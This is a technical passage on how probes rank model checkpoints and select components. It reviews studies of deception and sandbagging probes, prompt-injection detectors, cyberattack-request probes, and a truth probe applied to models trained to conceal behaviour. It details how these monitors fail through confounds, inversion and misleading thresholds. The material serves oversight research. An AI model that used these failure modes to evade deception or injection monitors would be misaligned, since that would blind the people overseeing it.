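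The probes may have learned the format of the text, since the role-playing examples are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, probes reached 0.99 to 1.00 on every model, including the smallest, which suggests that some superficial feature separates the two classes. The experiment doesn't show which feature this is or why the order reversed.

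These results don't contradict Apollo's, because the 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses and the small models only read them. A small model that reads another model's wrong answer isn't deceiving anyone, so its activations may contain no sign of deception. Developers face the same difficulty if they score every checkpoint on one fixed set of responses. The inputs are then identical, but the probe measures how each checkpoint processes deceptive text, which may not reflect how often the checkpoint itself deceives.

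If a probe is inverted, a developer who keeps the checkpoints with the lowest deception scores could systematically keep the more deceptive ones. Small test sets also add noise. When the researcher first used a single split of the role-playing data, with about 17 honest dialogues for validation, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. A difference of several points between two checkpoints could therefore come from the split alone.

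### Prompt-injection probes and the position in the conversation

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) identified the confounds in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Probes can screen this material with little compute by reading the agent's activations just before it acts.

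The usual test of a probe for prompt injections compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked conversations. The two groups also occur at different points in the conversation, and the injection makes the latest text longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only position and length. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the agent's activations, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

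They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also made a "look-alike" by replacing the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. The next table gives medians over six open models, in applications from the probes' training data.

| Probe | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
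| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
| Different classifier, same training data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% |
| Different classifier, with twins and look-alikes added | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |

The standard probe had learned something about injections, since it still ranked most attacks above their clean twins. But it also responded to position in the conversation and to instruction-like formatting, so most harmless cases scored above the default threshold of 0.5. The usual test gave all three probes an AUROC near 1.00, so it gave a developer almost no basis for choosing between them, although one was much better than the others.

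In new applications, the probe trained with added twins and look-alikes flagged only 6% of clean twins, but it also flagged only 58% of the attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Its scores were lower overall in those applications, so the default threshold was too high. A threshold that works for one application or checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another, even if the probe ranks examples well in both.

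Position and length matter for ranking checkpoints because one checkpoint may call more tools than another and read longer outputs. The standard probe could then give the two different average scores even if they encountered the same number of injections. Scoring both on the same recorded conversations would remove this source of difference. It still wouldn't show which checkpoint resists attacks better, because the labels record whether the agent has read an injection, not whether it obeys.

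### Long contexts

A probe also has to combine its scores for single tokens into one score, and this step can fail on longer text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts for training, and their tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, with or without a harmful request inserted.

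| Way of combining token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum, applied to a probe trained with attention weights | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request has almost no effect on the score of a long prompt. If 200 harmful tokens each score 3 and 900,000 harmless tokens each score −1 (invented numbers), the mean is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the harmful tokens.

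The maximum has the opposite problem, since it tends to rise with the length of the text. If the token scores were independent standard normal draws, the highest of 200 would average 2.75 and the highest of 900,000 nearly 4.9. Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum reduces both problems, because a harmful request usually raises the scores of several neighbouring tokens.

Checkpoints often produce answers of different lengths, which can distort a ranking when token scores are combined into one score per answer. If two checkpoints' answers both contain a 50-token deceptive passage, but one adds 500 harmless tokens and the other adds 50, the mean will make the more verbose checkpoint look less deceptive, while the maximum may make it look more deceptive. Comparing answers of similar length, or checking whether the ranking holds under two ways of combining token scores, would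 reveal the distortion.

Kramár and colleagues also selected among probes. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The test data all came from different distributions than the validation data. The selected version had a lower test loss than the median version, by 0.008 on average across designs but by only 0.003 for the typical design. The best version on the test data was often much better than the selected one. Changing the design reduced the loss far more, from 0.064 for the linear mean to 0.025 for the best design.

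### A frozen truth probe on fine-tuned models

A frozen probe may give misleading scores once training has changed the model, even on identical text. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) provides enough data to compare such a probe's scores with the model's behaviour.

The researchers trained models on about 40,000 invented documents per behaviour, which described a fictional AI company and the habits of its model. This is a common way to give a model a chosen belief or behaviour, but here it also raised the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. The researchers could reduce such errors by training the base model instead, before it had learned to act as an assistant, and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant, a method they call grafting.

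Their probe was a logistic regression on the unmodified model's activations, trained to separate true from false statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. When the researchers trained it on three of these subjects and tested it on the fourth, the AUROC averaged 0.947 on Qwen3-14B. They then froze the probe and used it on the fine-tuned models with statements such as "E exists in the real world", where E was a real, fictional or made-up person or thing.

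The frozen probe passed a simple check on general facts, but this didn't guarantee a stable score for the property of interest. On factual statements unrelated to these people and things, its AUROC was between 0.968 and 0.985 on the four directly trained Qwen models, compared with 1.000 on the unmodified one. Its AUROC for separating real from fictional or made-up things fell from 0.844 to an average of 0.649.

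Part of this fall reflects a real change in the models, because they also became worse at separating fact from fiction in their answers. The next table compares the probe with two measures of behaviour. Each measure is a gap, the model's average belief that real things exist minus its average belief that fictional and made-up things do. One uses the probabilities the model gives to two possible answers, such as "real" and "fictional", and the other uses full answers graded by another model. The gaps are calculated from the study's averages over four trained behaviours.

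| Version of Qwen3-14B | Frozen probe, AUROC | Gap in answer probabilities | Gap in graded answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.844 | 85 points | 97 to 99 points |
| Direct training | 0.649 | 35 | 54 |
| Direct, then concealment by KTO | 0.751 | 47 | 63 |
| Direct, then concealment by SFT | 0.907 | 54 | 90 |
| Grafted | 0.753 | 65 | 89 |
| Grafted, then concealment by KTO | 0.831 | 65 | 90 |
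| Grafted, then concealment by SFT | 0.912 | 57 | 91 |

Concealment is a second round of training that teaches the model to hide its new behaviour. SFT trains only on good example responses, while KTO also penalises bad ones.

Nutter and colleagues didn't use the probe to select models, but the table allows a rough test of doing so. Choosing the model with the highest probe score would select the grafted model with SFT concealment, even though the unmodified model did better on both measures of behaviour. The probe's rank correlation with behaviour was 0.89 for graded answers and 0.43 for answer probabilities.

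Whether selection succeeded depends on the measure. In graded answers, the selected model had a gap of 91 points and the seven versions averaged 82, so selection helped. In answer probabilities, its gap was 57 points and the average was 58, which would count as a hard failure. Graded answers are probably the better measure, because in four of the seven questions the two answers being compared typically made up less than 5% of the unmodified model's probability for what came next. Despite a correlation of 0.89, the best model was not ranked first.

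The probe also showed the larger change in the wrong category. In the directly trained Qwen models' answers, belief in made-up things rose from 6% to 60%, while belief in real things stayed at about 91%. The probe's average output for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. A developer who looked only at the probe would have concluded that the models had begun to doubt real things.

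On Llama-3.3-70B, the result depended on how one summarised the probe's output. Direct training reduced the average gap in probe score between real and made-up things from 28.6 to 11.1 points, but the AUROC for real against fictional or made-up things fell only from 0.843 to 0.819. The gap in the models' answer probabilities between real and made-up things also fell sharply, from 71 to 22 points. A developer who ranked these models by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, would have missed most of the damage.

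### Frozen and refitted probes during preference training

An informal experiment from 2026 suggests that refitted probes can find changes that frozen ones miss, but its results are preliminary. The experimenters trained Qwen3.6-27B for 200 steps to prefer responses that scored low on two probes, one for made-up claims and one for weak reasoning. On held-out data, the AUROC of the frozen probes stayed at about 0.50 and 0.34 across 11 checkpoints, including the starting model. When the experimenters trained a new probe on each checkpoint, the new probes' AUROC rose steadily from 0.472 to 0.528.

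The experimenters concluded that the model had learned something along a direction that the frozen probes didn't measure. The evidence for this is weak. The frozen probes were already at or below chance on the starting model, so they had little signal to lose. The refitted probe never got far from chance either. With 100 examples of each class (an invented number), an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the total rise was only 0.056. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble one another, so a smooth trend is weaker evidence than 11 independent measurements would be. The experiment used only one model and one training run, and the behavioural tests had 25 examples per task.

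An earlier version of the analysis produced identical scores at every checkpoint because the software had failed, without warning, to load the trained weights. The experimenters found the error when they compared each checkpoint's outputs with the original model's and saw no difference, though training should have changed them. If a frozen probe's score is exactly the same at every checkpoint, this check should be run before drawing conclusions about the model.

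### What refitting hides

A refitted linear probe can undo many of the differences between two checkpoints. Suppose training multiplies every activation vector $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$. A probe on the original checkpoint computes $w \cdot h + b$. On the new checkpoint, the weights $A^{-\top}w$ give exactly the same score:

$$(A^{-\top} w)\cdot(Ah) + b = w \cdot h + b .$$

A frozen probe would apply the old weights to the new activations and might fail completely. A refitted one can perform exactly as before. This is useful if the change is only a rotation of the activations that makes no difference to behaviour. But suppose $A$ shrinks the direction that carries the truth of a statement to a tenth of its former size. The later layers may then make less use of it, while the refitted probe multiplies its weight by ten and performs just as well. (A penalty on large weights limits this,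 so the strength of the penalty affects the ranking too.)

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how much such refitting interferes with choosing the right model. They used 20 vision networks and a public dataset in which people looked at three images and chose the odd one out. For each network, they learned a matrix $W$ that transforms the features before the similarity between images $i$ and $j$ is calculated:

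$$S_{ij} = (x_i W)\cdot(x_j W)$$

Here $x_i$ is the network's feature vector for image $i$. The probability that image $a$ is the odd one out rises with the similarity of the other two. After fitting $W$ to 4.5 million human choices, the researchers tested whether they could identify a network from its predictions.

1. Take one fitted network as the true model, and adjust the randomness of its choices to match how often people agree with one another.
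2. Use it to generate artificial choices.
3. Fit a new matrix for each of the 20 networks, including the true one, to these choices.
4. Select the network that best predicts held-out choices on new images, and check whether it is the true one.

The researchers repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network as the true model 30 times. A random pick would be right 5% of the time. Selection picked the true model less than 20% of the time with a few thousand artificial choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Reducing every network to the same number of features didn't help. When the researchers added ten more networks, accuracy levelled off near 70%.

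More data alone would probably not fix the remaining errors, because they were systematic. One network, a version of CLIP, was often selected when another network had generated the data. Networks whose features had to change a lot to fit the human choices were harder to identify, as were those whose transformed features spread over many dimensions. Fitting had removed some of the differences that would have identified them.

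Allowing less flexibility made the true network easier to identify but made the predictions less accurate. On the human data, the full matrix gave the best predictions, but several networks then performed about equally well, and none was significantly better than all the others. A developer who only wants good predictions may not care which of these networks scores highest, but it matters if the score is supposed to show which network represents the images most like people do. The same applies to a probe score meant to show which checkpoint represents honesty best.

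The problem is probably milder for an ordinary linear probe, because with 1,000 features it has 1,001 adjustable numbers, while the full matrix has a million. But the 20 networks differed in architecture and training, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run should be harder to distinguish because they are much more alike. Avitan and Golan didn't test either case, so their percentages shouldn't be applied directly to checkpoint selection.

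### Gains created by the probe's own training

Refitting also means deciding when to stop training each probe. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* that a poor stopping rule can create a false difference between probes. They studied probes that predict whether an image classifier's answer is correct. One probe received information about the classifier's output, such as its confidence. A second also received routing signals, which describe how the network distributed its computation. If the second probe does better, researchers often conclude that routing contains extra information about errors.

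To test this reasoning, Liang and colleagues kept the real confidences and routing signals but replaced the correctness labels with random draws that depended only on confidence, so routing could add no information beyond confidence. A small neural-network probe that used both still appeared to beat one that used confidence alone in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe never did.

The error came from using two different scores. The software stopped training when the probe's validation accuracy stopped improving, and kept the most accurate version. The researchers then compared the probes by log loss, which also depends on how confident a prediction is. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 is as accurate as one that gives it 0.95, but its log loss is 0.67 instead of 0.05. Choosing by accuracy can therefore keep a version whose probabilities are still poor.

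To isolate the cause, the researchers trained each probe for 100 passes through the data and used two methods to choose a version from the same run.

| | Version with best accuracy | Version with lowest log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pass chosen, confidence only | 18 | 56 |
| Average pass chosen, confidence and routing | 37 | 42 |
| Tests with a false gain | 50 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Choosing the confidence-only probe by accuracy gave a much earlier version, whose log loss was 0.0264 above that of the rule that generated the labels. Choosing by log loss reduced this excess to 0.0007. Most of the apparent gain from routing therefore came from the weakness of the probe it was compared with. A separate implementation of the probe produced 83 false gains in 120 tests when chosen by accuracy and none when chosen by log loss. Replacing the routing signals with random noise also produced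 80 false gains with accuracy and none with log loss.

The experiment compared two sets of inputs from one model, but the same thing could happen when a developer compares two checkpoints. Both checkpoints might encode a property equally well, but an accuracy-based rule might keep an early version of the probe for one and a late version for the other. The developer would then select the checkpoint with the better-trained probe. A logistic regression fitted to convergence avoids this particular problem because it has no stopping point to choose.

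A later checkpoint may also get a better linear probe score without containing more information, because it stores the same information in a form the probe can use more easily. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a quantity $O$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and an answer is more likely to be correct when $O$ is −1 or 1 than when it is 0. A linear probe on $O$ alone can't use this pattern, because −1 and 1 lie on opposite sides of 0. Adding $O^2$ as an input lowers the loss by about 0.026, even though $O$ already determines $O^2$.

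The corrected comparison removed false gains, but it also missed small real ones. When the researchers added a real routing signal worth about 0.005 in log loss, the comparison detected it in none of 20 trials in either of two settings. A more elaborate test, which reassigned the routing signals among examples according to an estimate of how routing depends on the output and refitted the probe each time, detected it in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. Failing to find a difference between two refitted probes is therefore weak evidence that the checkpoints are equally good.

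### Choosing between frozen and refitted probes

Frozen and refitted probes measure different things, so a disagreement between them can be informative. This table gives the most likely explanation for a change in their scores between checkpoints on the same labelled examples.

| Frozen probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Stays the same | The property is still readable, but along a different direction |
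| Falls | Falls | The property has become harder to read with a linear probe |
| Stays the same | Rises | The property has become easier to read along directions that the frozen probe ignores |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No sign of a change, though the average output may have shifted |

A frozen probe is a reasonable starting point for ranking neighbouring checkpoints because it applies the same measure to each and can detect a change in strength. Its offset may still shift between checkpoints. Comparing each checkpoint's average scores on a fixed set of true and false statements can reveal a general shift, but the Qwen results show that this check can miss a shift that affects only the property of interest.

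When the checkpoints are far apart in training, refitting the probe to each one may be the only workable option. The developer should then use the same examples, penalty and stopping rule for every checkpoint, and also fit the probe to a single checkpoint several times with different random splits. If the scores vary as much across those repeated fits as they do across checkpoints, the ranking is mostly noise.

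## Selecting attention heads, layers and features by probe accuracy

Researchers who select a part of one model, such as an attention head, don't have to compare scores between checkpoints, because all the candidates belong to the same network. But they often select a part so that they can intervene on it to change the model's behaviour, and a part where a probe can read a property may have little influence on that behaviour.

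### How inference-time intervention selects heads

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, usually by adding a fixed vector, so that it behaves differently without retraining.

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method from 2023, changes only a few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and uses probes to choose them. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, describe the steps:

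1. Collect positive examples, which show the wanted behaviour or ask for it, and negative examples, which don't. Record every head's output on them and fit a linear probe to each head.
2. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on validation examples and keep the top $K$.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on negative examples from the average on positive ones. Call the difference $v$.
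4. Whenever the model generates a token, shift the head's output $a$ along $v$:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The method uses the probes only to rank the heads, not to compute the shift. It therefore assumes that the heads where a property is easiest to read are also good places to change it.

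### Perfect probes and an ineffective intervention

Cai and colleagues tested ITI on Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, and selected 48 of them for each of five constraints on the model's answers. Each positive example was a question followed by an instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase", and the negative example was the same question alone. In the final test they gave the model only questions, so the steering had to replace the instruction. An answer counted as a success only if it met the constraint and was coherent and adequate.

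| Constraint | Heads with a perfect probe score | No steering | ITI | Best single vector in the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All lowercase | 745 | 0% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One sentence | 682 | 0% | 0.5% | 71% |
| No commas | 705 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Ends with a question | 643 | 16% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 650 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between probe accuracy and steering success is widest for the fixed ending, where 650 heads had perfect probe accuracy but steering succeeded 0.0% of the time. But every steering method scored 0% on this task in all three models, so choosing different heads might not have helped. The lowercase result is better evidence against selecting heads by probe accuracy, because adding one vector to the residual stream worked up to 89.5% of the time.

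ITI's lowercase result of 0% automatically meets half of the definition of a hard failure, since no random choice of heads could score lower. The other half, that a better choice existed, is unproven because Cai and colleagues didn't try other sets of heads. ITI did help on a different model, Gemma-2-9B, where it raised the share of correct decisions about using tools from 38.67% to 44.83%, about as much as most of the other steering methods did.

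Because 650 heads tied for first place and only 48 could be selected, the selection depended on the tie-breaking rule. If the tied heads were spread evenly across the model's 36 layers and the software took them in layer order, all 48 would come from the first three layers. Drawing at random from the tied heads would hardly be better than drawing at random from the whole model. Suppose that 50 heads (an invented number) actually control the ending and that all 50 have perfect scores. A random draw of 48 from the tied heads would contain $48 \times 50/650 \approx 3.7$ of them on average, compared with 2.1 for a draw from all 1,152 heads.

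The small validation set made ties more likely. With 40 examples, accuracy can change only in steps of 2.5 points, and a head with true accuracy $p$ gets a perfect score with probability $p^{40}$, which is 13% for a true accuracy of 95% and 67% for 99%. If all heads had the same true accuracy, that accuracy would have to be about 98.6% for 650 of them to score perfectly, so most heads could distinguish the two kinds of prompt. More examples would therefore probably not have made the ranking useful, because it would then have depended on tiny differences in that ability.

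The probing task was too easy because only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction. A probe could tell the two prompts apart using a head that only detects the extra words and has no effect on how the model carries out the instruction. Cai and colleagues consider such shortcuts plausible, though they didn't identify which cues the probes used. They suggest using probing examples that control for these cues, and choosing heads by the measured effect of intervening on them. One could, for instance, pair "Answer in lowercase" with "Answer in capitals", so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting an instruction.

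For the methods that add a vector to the residual stream, the researchers chose the layer by its steering results. On Qwen3-8B, the best of three candidate layers was layer 27 for lowercase, 18 for one sentence and 9 for ending with a question. Probe accuracy could not have identified these layers if it was equally high at all three. The researchers chose the layer and strength on the same 200 questions they used to score the methods, which inflates the reported rates. With 15 combinations of layer and strength, luck could add about four percentage points to a rate near 85%, but the gap between these methods and ITI on lowercase is far larger.

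### How often selected heads turn out to matter

A more direct test is to disable heads one at a time and check whether the selected ones matter most. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and ran this test on them. They selected heads using a circuit, a set of components that preserves the model's predictions when the rest are disabled. Each head's score was the number of the circuit's connections that ran through it, not a probe's accuracy.

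Sheng and Fu selected the ten highest-scoring heads for each of nine tasks, for a total of 90 selections. They then replaced each head's output with an average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. In an ordinary model, 31 of the 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest effects, compared with 46 in a model with three quarters of its weights fixed at zero. Random selection would give about 9.

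The score was therefore informative, but about half to two thirds of the selected heads fell outside the most influential tenth. The comparison with chance may also overstate how informative the score was. The selected heads were concentrated in certain layers, and if influential heads are common in those layers, even heads picked at random from them would exceed the chance figure of 9.

Ties also distorted Sheng and Fu's comparison of the top-ten lists of heads from the two kinds of model. They divided the number of shared heads by the number on at least one list and got 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head for every two pairs of lists, so the listing order had produced most of the apparent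 agreement. In models from another training run, ranking heads by their measured effects gave an overlap of 0.006, close to chance.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection with steering for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of the Gemma-2 model. The methods it tested each produced a direction in activation space for every concept. The researchers measured how well the direction separated text with the concept from text without it, then added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated instructions. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero.

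| Source of the direction | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature with the highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained to make text with the concept more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of the differences between pairs of examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
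| Autoencoder feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three methods didn't differ significantly in detection, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between detection and steering was only 0.29. Choosing the method with the highest AUROC would give a steering score of 0.239. The average was 0.18 and the best was 0.543, so this choice would capture about 16% of the possible gain over the average. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

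A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and automatic tools label the features in plain English. In the autoencoder rows, choosing each concept's feature by AUROC on labelled examples instead of by its plain-English label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. One likely reason is that AUROC tests the vector that reads a feature from the activations, while steering uses a separate vector that writes the feature back.

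A linear probe can also detect a concept well while pointing in a poor direction for steering. If both classes are normally distributed with averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the direction that separates them best is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives extra weight to directions with little noise. Suppose a concept raises one activation by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and raises another, independent activation by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probe's weights are proportional to $2/4 = 0.5$ for the first activation and $0.5/0.01 = 50$ for the second, so the second weight is 100 times as large. Steering along $w$ therefore changes almost only the second activation, although the concept changes the first four times as much as the second. If later layers use mainly the first activation, the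 steering will have little effect.

Probe directions sometimes steer well. In Cai and colleagues' lowercase test on Qwen3-8B, the probe's direction gave the best result, 89.5%. Whether a probe finds a useful direction seems to depend on the task, and we can't tell from its detection score.

### Removing a direction to test whether the model needs it

Successful steering shows that a large enough push along a direction can change behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction. A stricter test is to remove it. For a direction $d$ of length 1, one replaces each activation vector $h$ with

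$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

and checks whether the behaviour becomes less common. If it does, the model probably relied on something along $d$.

An informal experiment from 2026 applied this test to directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several small open models. The experimenter extracted each direction in two ways, as the difference between class averages and as the weights of a logistic regression. Both could steer in every case, but removing them gave mixed results:

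| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of averages | Removing the logistic regression direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, refusal | Suppressed it | Suppressed it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Suppressed it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Suppressed it | No effect |
| Mistral, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The Mistral difference of averages had an AUROC of only 0.49, so its failure is unsurprising. Detection was good in the other cases, with AUROCs of at least 0.91, but this didn't show which direction would suppress the behaviour. Neither extraction method was consistently better.

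The proposed explanation is that a difference of averages can mix the direction the model uses with a confound, such as how formal the prompts are. The experimenter removed the strongest direction of variation within each class and extracted the difference again to get a cleaned direction. Removing the cleaned direction on Gemma-2 lowered refusals by 17 points. The original and cleaned directions had a cosine of 0.54, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. If the model uses the cleaned direction, removing the original leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - 0.54^2} \approx 0.84$ of its length intact, which would explain why refusals persisted.

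The experimenter proposes using this cosine, with a threshold of 0.80, to choose between the two directions. The rule gave the right answer in all 22 cases, but the threshold was fitted to those same cases. The suppression test is better at confirming that a direction matters than at ruling one out, because when a behaviour is not suppressed, later layers may have rebuilt the missing information from other directions.

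### Heads that respond to difficult problems

Some selected heads still had an effect on new examples. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems from a model's activations. They kept one head in the last layer active at a time and measured how much its contribution along the probe's direction differed between hard and easy problems. Some heads raised the predicted difficulty on hard problems, and others raised it on easy ones.

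On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut that of the "easy" heads to a tenth. The probe's average prediction for problems of difficulty 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The increase was close to guaranteed, because the heads feed directly into the activations the probe reads and the researchers had chosen them for their effect on that probe.

They therefore repeated the process, using separate data to train the probe, choose the heads and test the result, and measured the change with a second, independently trained probe. They used random heads and heads with similarly large activations as controls. The table shows the change in the second probe's prediction, which should be negative when the intervention makes problems seem easier and positive when it makes them seem harder.

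| Intended change | Heads | Qwen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier | Similar activation size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Easier | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder | Similar activation size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

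The selected heads clearly beat both controls in two of the six comparisons, which aimed to make problems seem easier to the DeepSeek model and to Llama. On Qwen, random heads had a larger effect in the intended direction than the selected heads did. A strong pattern in the readout didn't predict a successful intervention, since Qwen had shown a clear pattern of "easy" and "hard" heads and Llama had shown almost none.

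The interventions also changed the length of the models' answers. With the "harder" setting, Llama's answers were 267 tokens longer than without intervention and 365 tokens longer than with random heads, even though the second probe's prediction barely moved. The selected heads evidently affect answer length, but it is unclear whether they do so by changing the model's representation of a problem's difficulty.

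### Selecting components for deception probes

Selection has worked better when the goal was detection. Probes trained on role-played deception often fail on other kinds of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether restricting a probe to certain directions would help. They applied principal component analysis to the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which finds perpendicular directions, called components, and orders them by how much the activations vary along each one. They kept the first 100 components, chose a subset, and trained a probe on the role-playing data using only that subset.

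Their greedy method starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on the new kind of deception, until no addition raises AUROC by more than 0.001. The method needs labelled examples of the new deception, which a developer facing an unknown shift wouldn't have, so its results are an upper bound on what selection could achieve. The researchers still scored each subset on examples they hadn't used to choose it.

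| Components used by the probe | Reports about insider trading | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy choice with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The greedy method needed about 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. So a good subset existed, and there was enough training data to fit a probe on it. On a third dataset, the probe without selection already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

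Ranking the components by how heavily the original probe relied on them did no better than using the full activations, apparently because that probe relied on features specific to role-playing. Choosing the components with the most variation also fell far short of the greedy method on both harder datasets. Even ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the new data failed on sandbagging, with an AUROC below 0.5. A component can separate the new examples well and still worsen a probe whose weights were fit to the old ones.

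Yoo and Skapars chose the 19 components in the middle row without using any data from the new datasets. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and had it describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. They kept the components that received the highest rating in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap to the greedy method on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging.

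Five components appeared in the greedy selections for more than one dataset, and three of them had received the highest rating. If 19 of the 100 components had that rating, five components picked at random would include at least three of those 19 about one time in 20. The result is encouraging, but the study covers one model, one training dataset and only two informative tests.

### Matching the selection score to the purpose

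Yoo and Skapars scored components on detection and also used them for detection, and the successful rankings concerned whether a component would work on different data. ITI and the autoencoder selection ranked candidates by detection but then used them for control. The difficulty heads fall between these two cases. Lee and colleagues chose them by their contribution to a probe, and an independent probe confirmed only part of the expected effect.

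ReFT-r1 suggests that detection and control can go together if training optimises both. For existing components, a probe can provide a shortlist if it excludes most of the candidates. In Cai and colleagues' fixed-ending task, keeping only the heads with perfect probe accuracy would have removed just 44% of the heads. A researcher could then choose among the remaining heads by intervening on them with some prompts, and measure the effect of the chosen heads on other prompts, with random heads as a control. Testing each of the 1,152 heads alone on 40 prompts would take 46,080 generated answers, and might still miss heads that matter only in combination.

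## Using a probe to select compared with using it to train

When a model selected by a probe does no better than a random pick, either the probe ranked the candidates badly or none of the candidates was any good. A developer can't tell which from the selected model alone, and needs to know how good the best candidate was. It also helps to know whether training differently would have produced a better model.

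### The five-arm comparison

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. Five arms, all scored on the same held-out data, are enough to find out where a selection went wrong. Three of them use the candidate pool: a random pick, the readout's pick and the oracle pick. The fourth is a model that gets further training of the ordinary kind. The fifth gets the same amount of training with an intervention, such as an extra term in the loss. Here are two invented cases, with accuracy in per cent:

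| Arm | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pick | 50 | 50 |
| Readout pick | 50 | 50 |
| Oracle pick | 70 | 52 |
| Ordinary training | 51 | 51 |
| Training with the intervention | 72 | 72 |

A developer who compared only the readout pick with the intervention would see a gap of 22 points in both cases. The oracle pick divides this gap into two parts. Write $R$ for the score of the readout pick, $O$ for the oracle pick and $I$ for the intervention:

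$$I - R = (O - R) + (I - O)$$

The first part is the loss from ranking the candidates poorly, and the second is the gain that no choice from this pool could have achieved. In case 1 the parts are 20 and 2 points, so the readout misranks the candidates, and a better readout could have come close to the intervention without any new training. In case 2 they are 2 and 20 points. Even a perfect readout would have gained only 2 points because the pool had no good candidates, so the developer has to change the training.

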